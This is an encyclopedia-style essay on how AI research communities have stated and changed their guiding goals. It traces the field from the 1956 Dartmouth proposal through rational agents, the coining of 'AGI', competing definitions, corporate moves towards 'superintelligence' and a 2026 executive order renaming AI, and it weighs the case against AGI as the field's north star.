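# Changing the guiding goals of AI research communities

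## What AI researchers have said they are aiming at

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers try to build machines that can do what otherwise takes human intelligence, such as using language, proving a theorem or planning a route. They usually date the field's start to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. They have argued about methods ever since, and for almost as long about what they should ultimately build. A guiding goal is a distant aim that researchers use to explain their work to outsiders and to choose among projects. The best known in AI today is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that matches people across most intellectual tasks. AGI is a fairly recent goal, at least under that name, and researchers declared several others before it.

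### Who the researchers are

"The AI research community" is a loose phrase for at least four groups. University researchers publish papers and train students. Company laboratories publish papers and build products, and a few of them, the frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose models. Learned societies run conferences and journals. Funders (foundations, government agencies, investors) decide which research to pay for.

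These groups can hold different goals because they answer to different people. A professor who thinks AGI is a confused idea can spend a whole career on medical imaging without ever mentioning AGI, but a start-up that has told its investors it will build AGI has much less freedom to work on something else.

Any claim about what "AI researchers" want depends on who answered the survey. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its community for a panel on the future of the field, and 475 people responded. Of these, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. Teun van der Weij reported in his *Shortform* on the forum LessWrong that 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly, while the other 23% preferred the direct pursuit of AGI. This is decent evidence that academic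 AI has not settled on AGI as its goal, but weak evidence about the frontier developers, whose staff made up an unknown part of the 19% and whose budgets strongly influence what the field builds.

### From Dartmouth to rational agents

The field's earliest stated goal appears in a grant application, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), which asked for a two-month study by ten men. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky held university posts, and their co-proposers were Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories. They started from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems "now reserved for humans" and improve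 themselves.

The proposal was a bit more careful than its reputation for hubris suggests. Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*, an excerpt from a 2026 book on the AI industry, says the founders' audacity set the tone for everything that followed, including a recurring cycle of hype and disappointment. But the proposers qualified their conjecture with "in principle" and promised only "a significant advance" on one or more of the problems that summer. They also wrote that the main obstacle was not a lack of machine capacity but their own inability to write programs that used the machines well, which is arguably the claim that has aged worst. According to the same excerpt, the computing power that developers use to train leading models has grown more than a hundred-million-fold since 2012, and this accounts for much of the recent progress.

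According to correspondence at the Rockefeller Archive Center, McCarthy asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 for two months, and Robert Morison, the foundation's director of biological and medical research, offered $7,500 for five weeks. Morison called the grant "a modest gamble for exploring a new approach" and told McCarthy that his colleagues hesitated to risk any substantial sum. The foundation therefore paid for the work without committing to its goal, as funders often do.

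McCarthy later recalled the workshop in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), a file in the SAILDART archive. He wrote that some invitees never came, most of the others stayed only briefly, and there was "no real joint work" and no report. Only two teams had results from running programs. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had one that proved theorems in logic, and Arthur Samuel had one that learned checkers. McCarthy still thought the summer was important, mostly because of the name "artificial intelligence". When he and Shannon wrote the proposal, they were also editing a collection of papers on related subjects, published in 1956 as *Automata Studies*. Shannon had wanted a modest title that didn't mention machine intelligence, and McCarthy found many of the papers they received pedestrian. He chose the new name for the summer study because he "wanted to nail the flag to the mast".

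Newell and Simon kept using the term "complex information processing" for some years. By McCarthy's account, the field eventually accepted that it was important to put its long-term goal in its name. He was writing from memory and was hardly neutral about a name he had coined, but the point seems right. The name also had a lasting effect, because anyone who joined the field afterwards took on the goal, at least nominally, just by stating their occupation.

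The Dartmouth group did not supply a way to tell when anyone had reached the goal. The British mathematician Alan Turing had offered one in 1950. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss, and he proposed a game to replace it. In the game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Other people later treated the game as a target, and imitating human conversation became the version of AI's aim that outsiders found easiest to grasp.

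According to the encyclopedia article *Artificial general intelligence*, the first generation of AI researchers were convinced that general machine intelligence was only a few decades away. Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but they were not. Funders cut their support in the 1970s, and by the 1990s many researchers avoided the label "AI". IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* contrasts the elusive progress toward human-like intelligence with the much greater progress in chess playing, medical diagnosis, forecasting and driving, where each system showed intelligence only within its own domain.

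*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, was the standard textbook of the 1990s and presented the field as the study of rational agents. An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, and it is rational if it acts to get the best outcome it can expect, given what it knows. A rational agent does not have to resemble a person or handle a broad range of tasks, so a route planner that does its one job as well as possible meets this standard. Researchers could make progress on the textbook's aim one problem at a time, and people built careers and companies on that work.

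### How "AGI" became a goal

According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the term "artificial general intelligence" became popular among computer scientists frustrated by what they saw as a narrowing of their field's original ambitions.

In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Ben Goertzel recounts how he chose the term for a book he and Cassio Pennachin were editing around 2002, on approaches to AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew would annoy colleagues because it implied that their work was not real AI. "Strong AI" was another option, but its opposite, "weak AI", unfairly described existing systems such as Deep Blue, which was strong at chess. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. Goertzel emailed friends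 for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel used it, although he thought "general" was misleading, because every real system will be better at some problems than at others, and considered "intelligence" poorly defined.

A few years later he learned that Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in a 1997 article, "Nanotechnology and International Security". In the passage, which a Stack Exchange contributor quotes, Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and could stand in for human intelligence in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". Gubrud was writing about the risks of future technology, while Goertzel and Legg, who arrived at the phrase independently, used it to name something to build.

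In 2008 and 2009 AAAI, a learned society, convened a panel on long-term AI futures. Its members met at Asilomar in California to consider the prospect of "human-level" machines, machines that surpass people, and people losing control of machines. The panel's task was to study these as possible consequences of the field's work, and AAAI did not adopt them as aims.

In about fifteen years, artificial general intelligence (AGI) went from a phrase in a book title to the stated goal of large organisations. Legg co-founded the London laboratory DeepMind in 2010 with general intelligence as its declared purpose, and Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI, which started in 2015, published a charter in 2018 that gives its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". This mission concerns outcomes, and OpenAI said it would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to achieve that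 outcome. But it also committed itself to trying to build AGI directly, arguing that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough and that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have any influence. It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI before it did.

### Three definitions of AGI

There is no agreed definition of AGI. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) collects many definitions from companies and academics, most of which fall into one of three groups.

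OpenAI's charter contains the best-known economic definition of artificial general intelligence, which compares machines with people at paid work. Google DeepMind uses a cognitive definition, which compares them at mental tasks, paid or not. The researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that both comparisons can mislead, because a developer can achieve good performance on almost any known task with enough data and tuning. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills.

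| Definition | Wording | What would count |
|---|---|---|
| Economic (OpenAI) | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Doing most paid work better than people do, with little supervision |
| Cognitive (Google DeepMind, in Fletcher and Khan) | "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks" | Equalling people at most mental tasks |
| Learning (Chollet, in Fletcher and Khan) | Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills | Mastering unfamiliar tasks after little preparation |

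An older and more mathematical definition, published by Legg and Marcus Hutter in 2007, describes intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. Their formula adds up the reward an agent can expect in every environment that a computer could simulate, and gives more weight to environments with short descriptions. The definition restores the breadth missing from the textbook's rational agent. Nobody can compute the sum exactly, so it has been more useful to theorists than to people who want to test a product.

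The differences between definitions affect whether current models count as AGI. Fletcher and Khan report that Daniela Amodei, president of Anthropic, which sells the model Claude, has compared Claude's coding to that of the company's top engineers and has speculated that some current models have already reached a kind of AGI. She has an interest in the answer, and coding is only one skill. Still, models like Claude now perform plausibly across a very wide range of desk tasks. Someone who reads "most cognitive tasks" as "most of what an average person can do by reading and typing" can make a fair case that Claude meets the cognitive definition.

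It is much harder to argue that Claude meets the economic standard. A good deal of paid work is physical, and a language model cannot fit a boiler or lift a patient. For office work, Obsolete compares today's frontier models to a consultant whom a firm can hire only once. Each consultant can read up on what its predecessors did, but does a finite amount of work before a new one takes over. Such a consultant can be very useful and still fall well short of "highly autonomous". It is unclear whether Claude meets Chollet's standard, since strong results might reflect real generality or heavy training on similar tasks, and outsiders who cannot inspect the training data will struggle to tell which.

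Both comparisons to humans are also ambiguous because, as Fletcher and Khan point out, "humans" could mean the best person at each task, an average person, or a person picked at random. Several researchers have proposed fixes, such as grading systems by level instead of looking for a single threshold.

Forecasts give some idea of how much the wording matters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, discusses a large 2023 survey of people who publish on AI. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work, it was 2116. Changes in how the question was put could shift the answer by another ten to fifteen years. The survey is a few years old, and other forecasting methods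 point to the 2030s, so the 69-year gap between the two dates is more useful than the dates. Wording doesn't explain all disagreement about AGI, since Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training who use the same definition and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

### Superintelligence

Superintelligence is AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The idea is older than the term AGI. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of machines builds a more capable successor. For decades, superintelligence was mostly a subject for futurists and people worried about the outcome, and no major laboratory advertised it as a product.

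That changed in 2025. Meta set up a division named Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Microsoft formed a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, another of DeepMind's founders, who described its aim as "humanist superintelligence". On Fletcher and Khan's reading, Microsoft now treats AGI as a step towards a further goal. In September 2026, the White House announced in a *Fact Sheet* (2026) that the US government was adopting "superintelligence" as its official name for all AI, a use that has little to do with the definition above.

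OpenAI's vocabulary has also changed, though it is hard to say how far its aim has. The 2018 charter uses the abbreviation AGI twelve times. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a statement by the company's chief executive that is about twice as long as the charter, uses it twice. Altman writes of "superintelligence" that a few companies might come to control, and gives OpenAI's goal as putting "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". The mission sentence, however, is nearly word for word the same as in the charter. Word counts are crude evidence, and a reader could fairly describe this as a new goal, the old goal with a higher bar, or a change in which terms are fashionable.

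Can a research community deliberately change a goal like this, and how would anyone know that it had? Should AI researchers give up AGI as a goal, and if so, what should replace it? If they keep it, can it inspire them without determining what they build?

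## What a guiding goal is, and what counts as changing it

A guiding goal can be used to explain research to outsiders without being used to choose among projects. A laboratory head who mentions AGI in every speech, but would fund the same projects without it, uses the goal only to explain. This makes it hard to tell when a community has changed its goal, because outsiders hear the explanations but don't see how most projects are chosen.

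### Forecasts, benchmarks, methods and names

People often confuse a goal with a forecast. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and found that 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% took neither side. A person can think AGI is inevitable without wanting it, just as they can with a recession. But the researchers who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely to want developers to build AI as quickly as possible. People who want AGI may talk themselves into expecting it, or people who expect it may see no point in waiting, and a single survey can't show which.

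A benchmark is a test with a score, which researchers use as a stand-in for a goal they cannot measure directly. Researchers who drop a benchmark have usually kept the goal it stood for. For decades, chess was a benchmark for machine intelligence. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, hardly anyone concluded that AI had been achieved, and researchers looked for harder tests.

Opinions about methods are also easy to misread as opinions about goals. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% of respondents to AAAI's 2025 survey thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Someone could share that opinion, still want AGI more than anything else, and treat it as a reason to try another approach.

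The name of a field is probably the least reliable sign of its goal. McCarthy named "artificial intelligence" after a long-term goal, but a person who designs spam filters also works in AI and doesn't need to believe in thinking machines. Researchers can keep the same name through several goals, or change it and keep nearly everything else, as the US government did in 2026.

### What organisations declare and what they do

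The sociologist Charles Perrow distinguished an organisation's official goals from its operative goals in "The Analysis of Goals in Complex Organizations" (1961), which draws mostly on research about hospitals. Official goals are the general purposes stated in the organisation's charter, annual reports and executives' speeches. Operative goals are the ends it pursues through its actual policies, whether or not they match the official goals.

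Perrow thought official goals were too vague to settle most decisions. If a company's official goal is to make a profit, its managers still have to decide whether to make a few good products or many cheap ones, and whether to seek quick, risky profits or slow, steady ones. Their answers are the company's operative goals. These can serve the official goal, have nothing to do with it or undermine it.

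He also theorised that operative goals come from the group that handles an organisation's most critical task, because that group tends to gain control and its interests then shape what everyone else does. Trustees tended to dominate hospitals while money and public acceptance were the main problems. Doctors gained power as medicine became more technical, and administrators gained it once coordinating specialists became the main difficulty. A hospital's staff could therefore come to pursue quite different goals without anyone changing the charter.

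Unlike a hospital, AI research as a whole has no board or budget. AAAI can convene panels and publish reports, but it cannot bind its own members, let alone Google. Nobody has the authority to announce or repeal the field's goal. "Stated goal" is a better term than "official goal" because a research field has no officials. The stated goal of AI is a collection of separate statements by founders, chief executives, textbook writers and funders, and the most prominent speakers get the most weight. O'Donovan and colleagues complain that a few technology leaders and well-known scientists dominate the public debate, and that outsiders hear relatively little from the people who do the research.

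The concept of operative goals can be applied more easily to fields as well as organisations. An observer can infer these goals from what funders pay for, what reviewers accept, which results earn someone a job, and what people stop doing. But the goals they find depend on how they measure the field, since university researchers make up a large part of it by headcount, while a few companies account for a large part of its spending on computers.

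A field's operative goal can also shift without anyone changing their mind. If the companies pursuing AGI grow tenfold while the universities stay the same size, someone who judges the field's goal by its funding will see it turn towards AGI.

Perrow's theory of control seems to fit AI fairly well. Francesca Rossi, then president of AAAI, wrote in its 2025 report that more and more researchers work in companies, where the necessary hardware is easier to get. If computing power is the critical input, the theory predicts that whoever can pay for it will set the operative goal. Most of the researchers who responded to O'Donovan and colleagues' survey agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research.

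### Four tests of a real change

Four kinds of evidence help show whether a community has changed its guiding goal. Listed roughly from easiest to hardest to fake, they are the words people use, where the money goes, how people measure success, and which projects they have stopped doing.

An executive can rewrite a mission statement in an afternoon, and the staff can carry on as before. Sociologists call this kind of gap between what an organization says and what it does "decoupling". New wording still matters as an early sign of a changing goal, because people who want to coordinate on a new goal need a name for it. Yann LeCun and colleagues supplied a name when they proposed a substitute for AGI, but any further change depended on other people's budgets and plans.

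Funding is better evidence, but an observer has to look at how funders divide it as well as at the total, because a company that doubles its spending on everything has not changed its priorities. Researchers are also skilled at describing work they already planned in the language of the latest call for proposals, so a new funding line can pay for a lot of work they would have done anyway.

The measures of success include benchmarks, promotion criteria, bonuses and the conditions a product must meet before launch. If a laboratory's managers say they now want reliable medical AI but keep celebrating the top score on a general reasoning test, their staff will sensibly work on raising the score.

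The most convincing evidence that a guiding goal has changed is a project that would have gone ahead under the old goal and now does not. If a new goal rules nothing out, nobody is using it to choose between projects. This is also the hardest evidence to find, because projects that nobody starts leave few records, and people abandon projects for many reasons, such as a lack of money or a rival who finished first. The ideal case would be a project that was affordable, feasible and attractive under the old goal, and that its backers gave up because it did not serve the new one.

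### Renaming AI by executive order

The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) is a nearly pure example of a change in wording. In it, Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents.

Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* gives Trump's official reason for the name change: current systems far exceed what people envisioned when they named the field. He was blunter that morning, according to the government-technology news site MeriTalk: "We don’t want to hear artificial because it’s not artificial." The change also had a political motive and was aimed more at voters than at researchers. Hindustan Times describes it as an attempt to improve the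 public's increasingly negative view of AI, and cites a poll in which 71% wanted stricter guardrails and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community.

The order did not change the legal definition. "Super Intelligence" now covers whatever "artificial intelligence" covers in an existing statute. As quoted on the legal database page Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, that definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people, so it covers even a spam filter. An earlier Trump order, in the Federal Register (2025), used the same definition under the old name. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'* for the news site Defense One, pointed out that the new name was already a term of art. It refers to a hypothetical machine far beyond human ability, so federal officials now have one phrase for both that machine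 and ordinary software.

There is very little to report on the other tests. In *What's In A Name?* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter advised clients that the order changes no statute, places no obligations on private parties and contains no penalty. Agencies do not have to revise existing regulations, contracts or grants. The order does not redirect research money, set a new measure of success or stop any project. The most visible result so far is that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary AI standards, has said it is updating its communications.

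One part of the order could eventually affect research itself. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a statutory definition of "Super Intelligence". According to MeriTalk, Kratsios also had to assess whether the new definition should modify or replace the existing definition of AI, and to identify related changes to other laws. Only Congress can enact such a definition. Agencies use the current one in grant programmes, contract requirements and reporting duties, according to Mondaq (2026), a site that publishes legal commentary. If Congress enacted a definition that covered only the most capable systems, it could, for example, steer grants towards people who work on them.

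The 60 days ran out on 28 November 2026. There seem to have been no news reports by then that Kratsios had delivered the proposal. This is only weak evidence that he missed the deadline, because Arnold & Porter note that the order does not specify whether the proposal will become public. He may have given it to the president privately.

That same Saturday, Trump attacked a Fox News host for saying "artificial". He announced that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates public companies, would soon make the new term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports that a binding rule would probably need a formal process with a cost-benefit analysis, and that companies could challenge it as compelled speech under the First Amendment. Elon Musk did correct himself from "AI" to "SI" at a White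 House event. But Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* reports that the term has failed to find acceptance, even after Trump wrote in October that the White House considers anyone who uses the old one "THE ENEMY". The renaming has struggled even to change the words people use outside the executive branch.

By contrast, a bill from the same month by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would outlaw superintelligence in the older sense, or something near it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. This is close to Google DeepMind's definition of AGI, so the ban would apparently cover AGI as well.

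The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had its staff and rules in place. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) reports that the pause would cover systems that take at least 10²⁵ computing operations to train, and that individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. Both versions of the bill have gone to committees, and neither has become law.

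If Congress banned certain AI projects, developers would have to stop work they would otherwise have carried out. That alone wouldn't show that AI researchers had changed their guiding goal. They might still want to do the banned work, and might resume it when the ban ended or move to a country without one. Stopping a project is evidence of a new goal only if people stopped it because of that goal.

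### Company heads who went off "AGI"

Several heads of AI companies moved away from the term "AGI" in 2024 and 2025, while their companies' spending on AI kept rising. Dario Amodei of Anthropic chose "powerful AI" instead in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta published a letter about "personal superintelligence". The next month Sam Altman of OpenAI told CNBC that "AGI" was not a very useful term, because people define it in so many ways. In November Mustafa Suleyman explained what Microsoft meant by "humanist superintelligence".

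Amodei's case is the easiest to classify. He described powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and able to run as millions of copies. This is at least as ambitious as the common definitions of AGI. He openly changed the label because he thought "AGI" had picked up too much science fiction and hype.

Zuckerberg's letter had more content. He wanted everyone to have an assistant that knows them well and helps them pursue their own aims, and he contrasted this with companies that, he said, wanted to automate all valuable work centrally. They disagree about who should direct AI, but that disagreement has little to do with how general AI should be.

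Meta also moved people and money. It recruited researchers, at extraordinarily high pay, for its new superintelligence division. In October 2025 it cut about 600 jobs in that division, including some in its long-standing fundamental research group, but spared the team building its most capable models. Some work presumably stopped, so Meta's operative goal may well have really changed. If so, it shifted towards highly capable general systems just as Zuckerberg was moving away from the phrase "general intelligence", which he had used in early 2024 to describe the company's long-term aim.

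Suleyman came closest to describing a different goal. He said that he did not want an unbounded system with a high degree of autonomy, and his examples included medical diagnosis and clean energy. A company that built only systems for purposes like these would not be pursuing AGI. But Microsoft was also training its own general-purpose language models, and it had only just become free to do so at the largest scale. Its contract with OpenAI had restricted its independent pursuit of AGI until the two companies renegotiated in October 2025. It therefore seems more likely that Microsoft was entering the race to build AGI than leaving it.

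Rising spending doesn't show whether the goal has changed, since a new goal would cost money too. Better evidence would be a company giving up a large general-purpose training run that it could afford, because the run no longer fitted its aim. Without such an example, the simplest reading is that the executives changed the label and in some cases made the target more ambitious. Dropping a vague word can still be worthwhile because it forces people to describe the machine they have in mind, as Amodei's essay does fairly well. But "superintelligence" is at least as vague as "AGI", so most of the new vocabulary doesn't help much.

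### What researchers say they want

A few executives can change their vocabulary in a few months, but finding out what many thousands of researchers want takes a survey, and few surveys have included a direct question about this.

The most cited evidence is the AAAI survey, in which respondents favored an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over the direct pursuit of AGI by 77% to 23%. Probably fewer than the full sample of 475 answered this question, because AAAI let respondents choose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% of them, or roughly 260 people, answered the questions about reasoning. If the AGI questions attracted the same share, the 77% amounts to about 200 people. Those who chose the AGI questions probably care more than average about AGI, whether for or against, and it is hard to guess which way this skews the result. About a fifth of all respondents were students, and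 53% came from North America.

The bigger problem is that the two options do not exclude each other, yet respondents apparently had to pick one, since the percentages add up to 100. An acceptable balance of risk and benefit is a condition on any system that people might build, while AGI is a particular kind of system. The 77% could therefore include researchers who fully agree with OpenAI's charter, which includes both AGI and broad benefit as goals, as well as researchers who think AGI is nonsense. Few people would say that they prefer an unacceptable balance of risk and benefit, so the 23% is more surprising than the 77%.

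A second question from the same survey supports this reading. In it, 70% of respondents opposed halting research aimed at AGI until full safety and control mechanisms exist. If the same people answered both questions, at least 47% of them put acceptable risk first and also opposed a halt on those terms. They may still not have wanted AGI as the field's goal. Someone can oppose a ban because they value academic freedom, or because they think "full" safety is an impossibly high standard, without wanting to work on AGI themselves. The survey shows that most respondents wanted conditions on AGI research, but not that they wanted the field to pursue a different goal.

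The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues is much larger, though also less direct. In the summer of 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers on a preprint server. They analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of those invited, and 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The researchers acknowledge that people who answer a long unpaid questionnaire about AI and society are unlikely to be typical. They also left AGI undefined, so the 51% who called it inevitable may have had quite different machines in mind.

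None of the survey's reported questions was about what the field should aim for, but some of the answers provide indirect evidence. When asked how governments should change their funding for AI, respondents favoured health care and education and were much less keen on military uses. About 5% chose hype as their greatest worry, 3% chose existential risk (a catastrophe such as human extinction), and only 1% chose a slowdown in progress. A community committed to achieving AGI might be expected to worry more about a slowdown, although in 2024 one may just have seemed unlikely.

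Company researchers do not seem to repeat their employers' message. In the same survey, 7% of those in firms named hype as their main worry, against 4% of the others. They were also more inclined to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Their views were close to those of academics on whether developers should need permission to train models on other people's text and images. This is weak evidence about frontier developers, because the survey grouped them with every other kind of company, but it is still a reason not to assume that staff share a chief executive's stated goal.

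Three other surveys that O'Donovan and colleagues review are even further from the question, because a researcher could give almost any answer to them and still be for or against AGI as a goal. Bao and colleagues grouped 2,352 AI scientists by how they see the technology's effects, and the largest group, at 41%, expected both high risks and high benefits. The Pew Research Center found that the 1,013 AI experts it surveyed wanted more regulation, as the public did, but were more optimistic about the technology. The 2023 survey that produced the forecasts of 2047 and 2116 had 2,778 respondents and asked mainly for dates and probabilities. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for such forecasts treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future.

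A better survey might ask researchers to divide a fixed budget between general-purpose systems and particular applications, and to name what they would cut. That would at least test whether the goal helps them choose between projects. But it would still measure the wishes of people who mostly do not control the largest budgets. O'Donovan and colleagues began with the hypothesis that AI researchers have some influence over where the technology goes, and they concede that private capital and national security may have more influence.

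## The case for and against AGI as the field's goal

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that AGI is the wrong guiding goal for the field. The position paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences, and its sixteen authors work at universities, non-profits and companies including Google. They object to how AGI affects the way people choose research, and most of their argument applies whether or not anyone can build AGI.

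They don't set the argument out in numbered steps, but it goes roughly like this:

1. AI researchers have a special responsibility to help everyone else tell hype from reality.
2. To do that, they need goals that they can state precisely and justify on scientific, engineering or social grounds.
3. Six common problems, or "traps", make such goals harder to set.
4. Talk of AGI makes all six traps worse.
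5. A better definition of AGI would not repair enough of the damage.
6. Many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people, would serve the field better than one large goal.
7. So researchers should stop treating AGI as their north star.

Only premises 4 and 5 are specifically about AGI. The others would count just as much against "curing all disease" or any other vague large goal, so someone who likes large goals in general will probably reject premise 2 or 6. For everyone else, whether to accept the argument depends a lot on premise 4.

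Borhane Blili-Hamelin, the lead author, told Justin Hendrix of Tech Policy Press in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* (2025) that every problem in the paper's section on bad science exists independently of AGI. He thinks the vagueness of AGI makes those problems much worse. A natural test would be to compare how well results hold up in papers that invoke AGI and in similar papers that do not. The paper relies on examples and plausible mechanisms instead.

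### The six traps

"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" describes an "illusion of consensus," in which people who share a word assume that they share a goal. In January 2025 Masayoshi Son, who runs the investment company SoftBank, told President Trump at the White House to expect AGI within Trump's term. Margaret Mitchell, who coauthored the paper, wondered what listeners thought Son meant. On OpenAI's definition he was promising machines that outperform people at most paid work, and on Chollet's, machines that learn new skills efficiently. Any popular and vague word can cause this confusion, and the paper mentions "privacy" and "fairness" as other contested terms. It doesn't treat contested terms as bad in themselves, but raises the concern that people who use "AGI" skip the argument about what to build.

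"Supercharging bad science" covers several ways unclear aims lead to unreliable results. One research team said a model that could link particular objects to a wider visual scene showed "imagination", but didn't check whether this had anything to do with what people do when they imagine. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also complain that researchers blur exploratory work, which looks for patterns, with confirmatory work, which tests a hypothesis stated in advance. If the hypothesis is that a model is "a step towards AGI", almost any good result will seem to confirm it. These problems can arise without AGI as a goal, but that goal probably makes them unusually likely.

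Researchers are "presuming value-neutrality" when they present a choice about what matters as purely technical. The paper's example is Legg and Hutter's mathematical definition of intelligence, which gives more weight to environments with shorter descriptions. By that measure, a simple game can count for more than a hospital ward because its description is shorter. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would apply to any agent, but leaving out what people care about is itself a decision about what to reward. The same problem affects every goal defined by a word of praise, such as "intelligence" or "health", but would not affect a goal like "predict the shapes of proteins".

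In a "goal lottery", a goal wins because of incentives, circumstances or luck, largely regardless of its merits. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's definition of AGI, which refers to "economically valuable work". A company that needs revenue has an obvious reason to choose that yardstick, whether or not it serves science or society. The same could happen to any goal that depends on commercial funding. Luck can also lead to good results. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite an argument that deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, revived in the 2010s largely because suitable hardware happened to be available.

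"Generality debt" is the paper's term for calling a system general in order to put off deciding what it is for. It alludes to "technical debt", the extra work programmers create for themselves later by taking shortcuts. In Mitchell's example, developers train a model on newspapers, blog posts, fan fiction and pictures of cats, and describe the mixture as general. They then cannot predict how the model will behave because they never examined the data. This trap is the most specific to AGI, since the word "general" is in the name. But putting off the decision is sometimes worthwhile. People keep finding unplanned uses for general-purpose models, and a developer who had to settle every use in advance would lose much of the benefit.

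The last trap, "normalized exclusion", is the habit of leaving affected people and relevant experts out of the choice of goals. In December 2024 journalists reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had signed an agreement under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it developed systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. The two companies had decided between themselves what would count as reaching a goal they advertised as being for everyone. According to the paper, even top research universities have only a fraction of the computing power that large companies use. Any goal that needed so much hardware would put universities at this disadvantage, though the present route to AGI needs more than most.

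So only generality debt is closely tied to AGI, though presuming value-neutrality is partly tied to it. A field that replaced AGI with another large and vague goal would keep most of these problems.

### Two attempts at a better definition

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider the objection that AGI is a good goal and researchers only need to define it properly. They admit that they cannot rule out a definition that avoids the traps they describe.

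*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) is one attempt to define AGI. The team came mostly from Google DeepMind and included Shane Legg, who suggested the term "AGI" to Goertzel. They reviewed nine existing definitions and drew six principles from them. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it. It should cover both breadth and quality of performance, and require mental skills, including the ability to learn new ones, but not physical skills. Showing that a system could do a task should be enough, even if nobody uses it for that task. The tasks should be ones that people value in real life, and the definition should mark stages of progress rather than a single endpoint.

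They turned these principles into a grid that classifies systems by performance and breadth ("narrow" or "general"). A system's level is the minimum performance it reaches on most of the relevant tasks, so a general system can excel at a few tasks and still have a low rating.

| Level | Performance required | Examples of narrow systems | General systems in September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
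| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

Morris and colleagues thought level 2, "Competent AGI", best matched what most people had meant by AGI. They put OpenAI's definition at level 4. They also treated capability and autonomy separately, so a developer could build a very capable system and still choose to use it only as a tool.

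The grid makes disagreements easier to see, but nobody can use it to rate a system unambiguously. Morris and colleagues did not say which tasks count or what share of them a system must pass, though they suggested the share would be very high and probably below 100%. They acknowledged this gap and called it a research question. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a further criticism by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who object to treating generality as all or nothing and propose five degrees of it.

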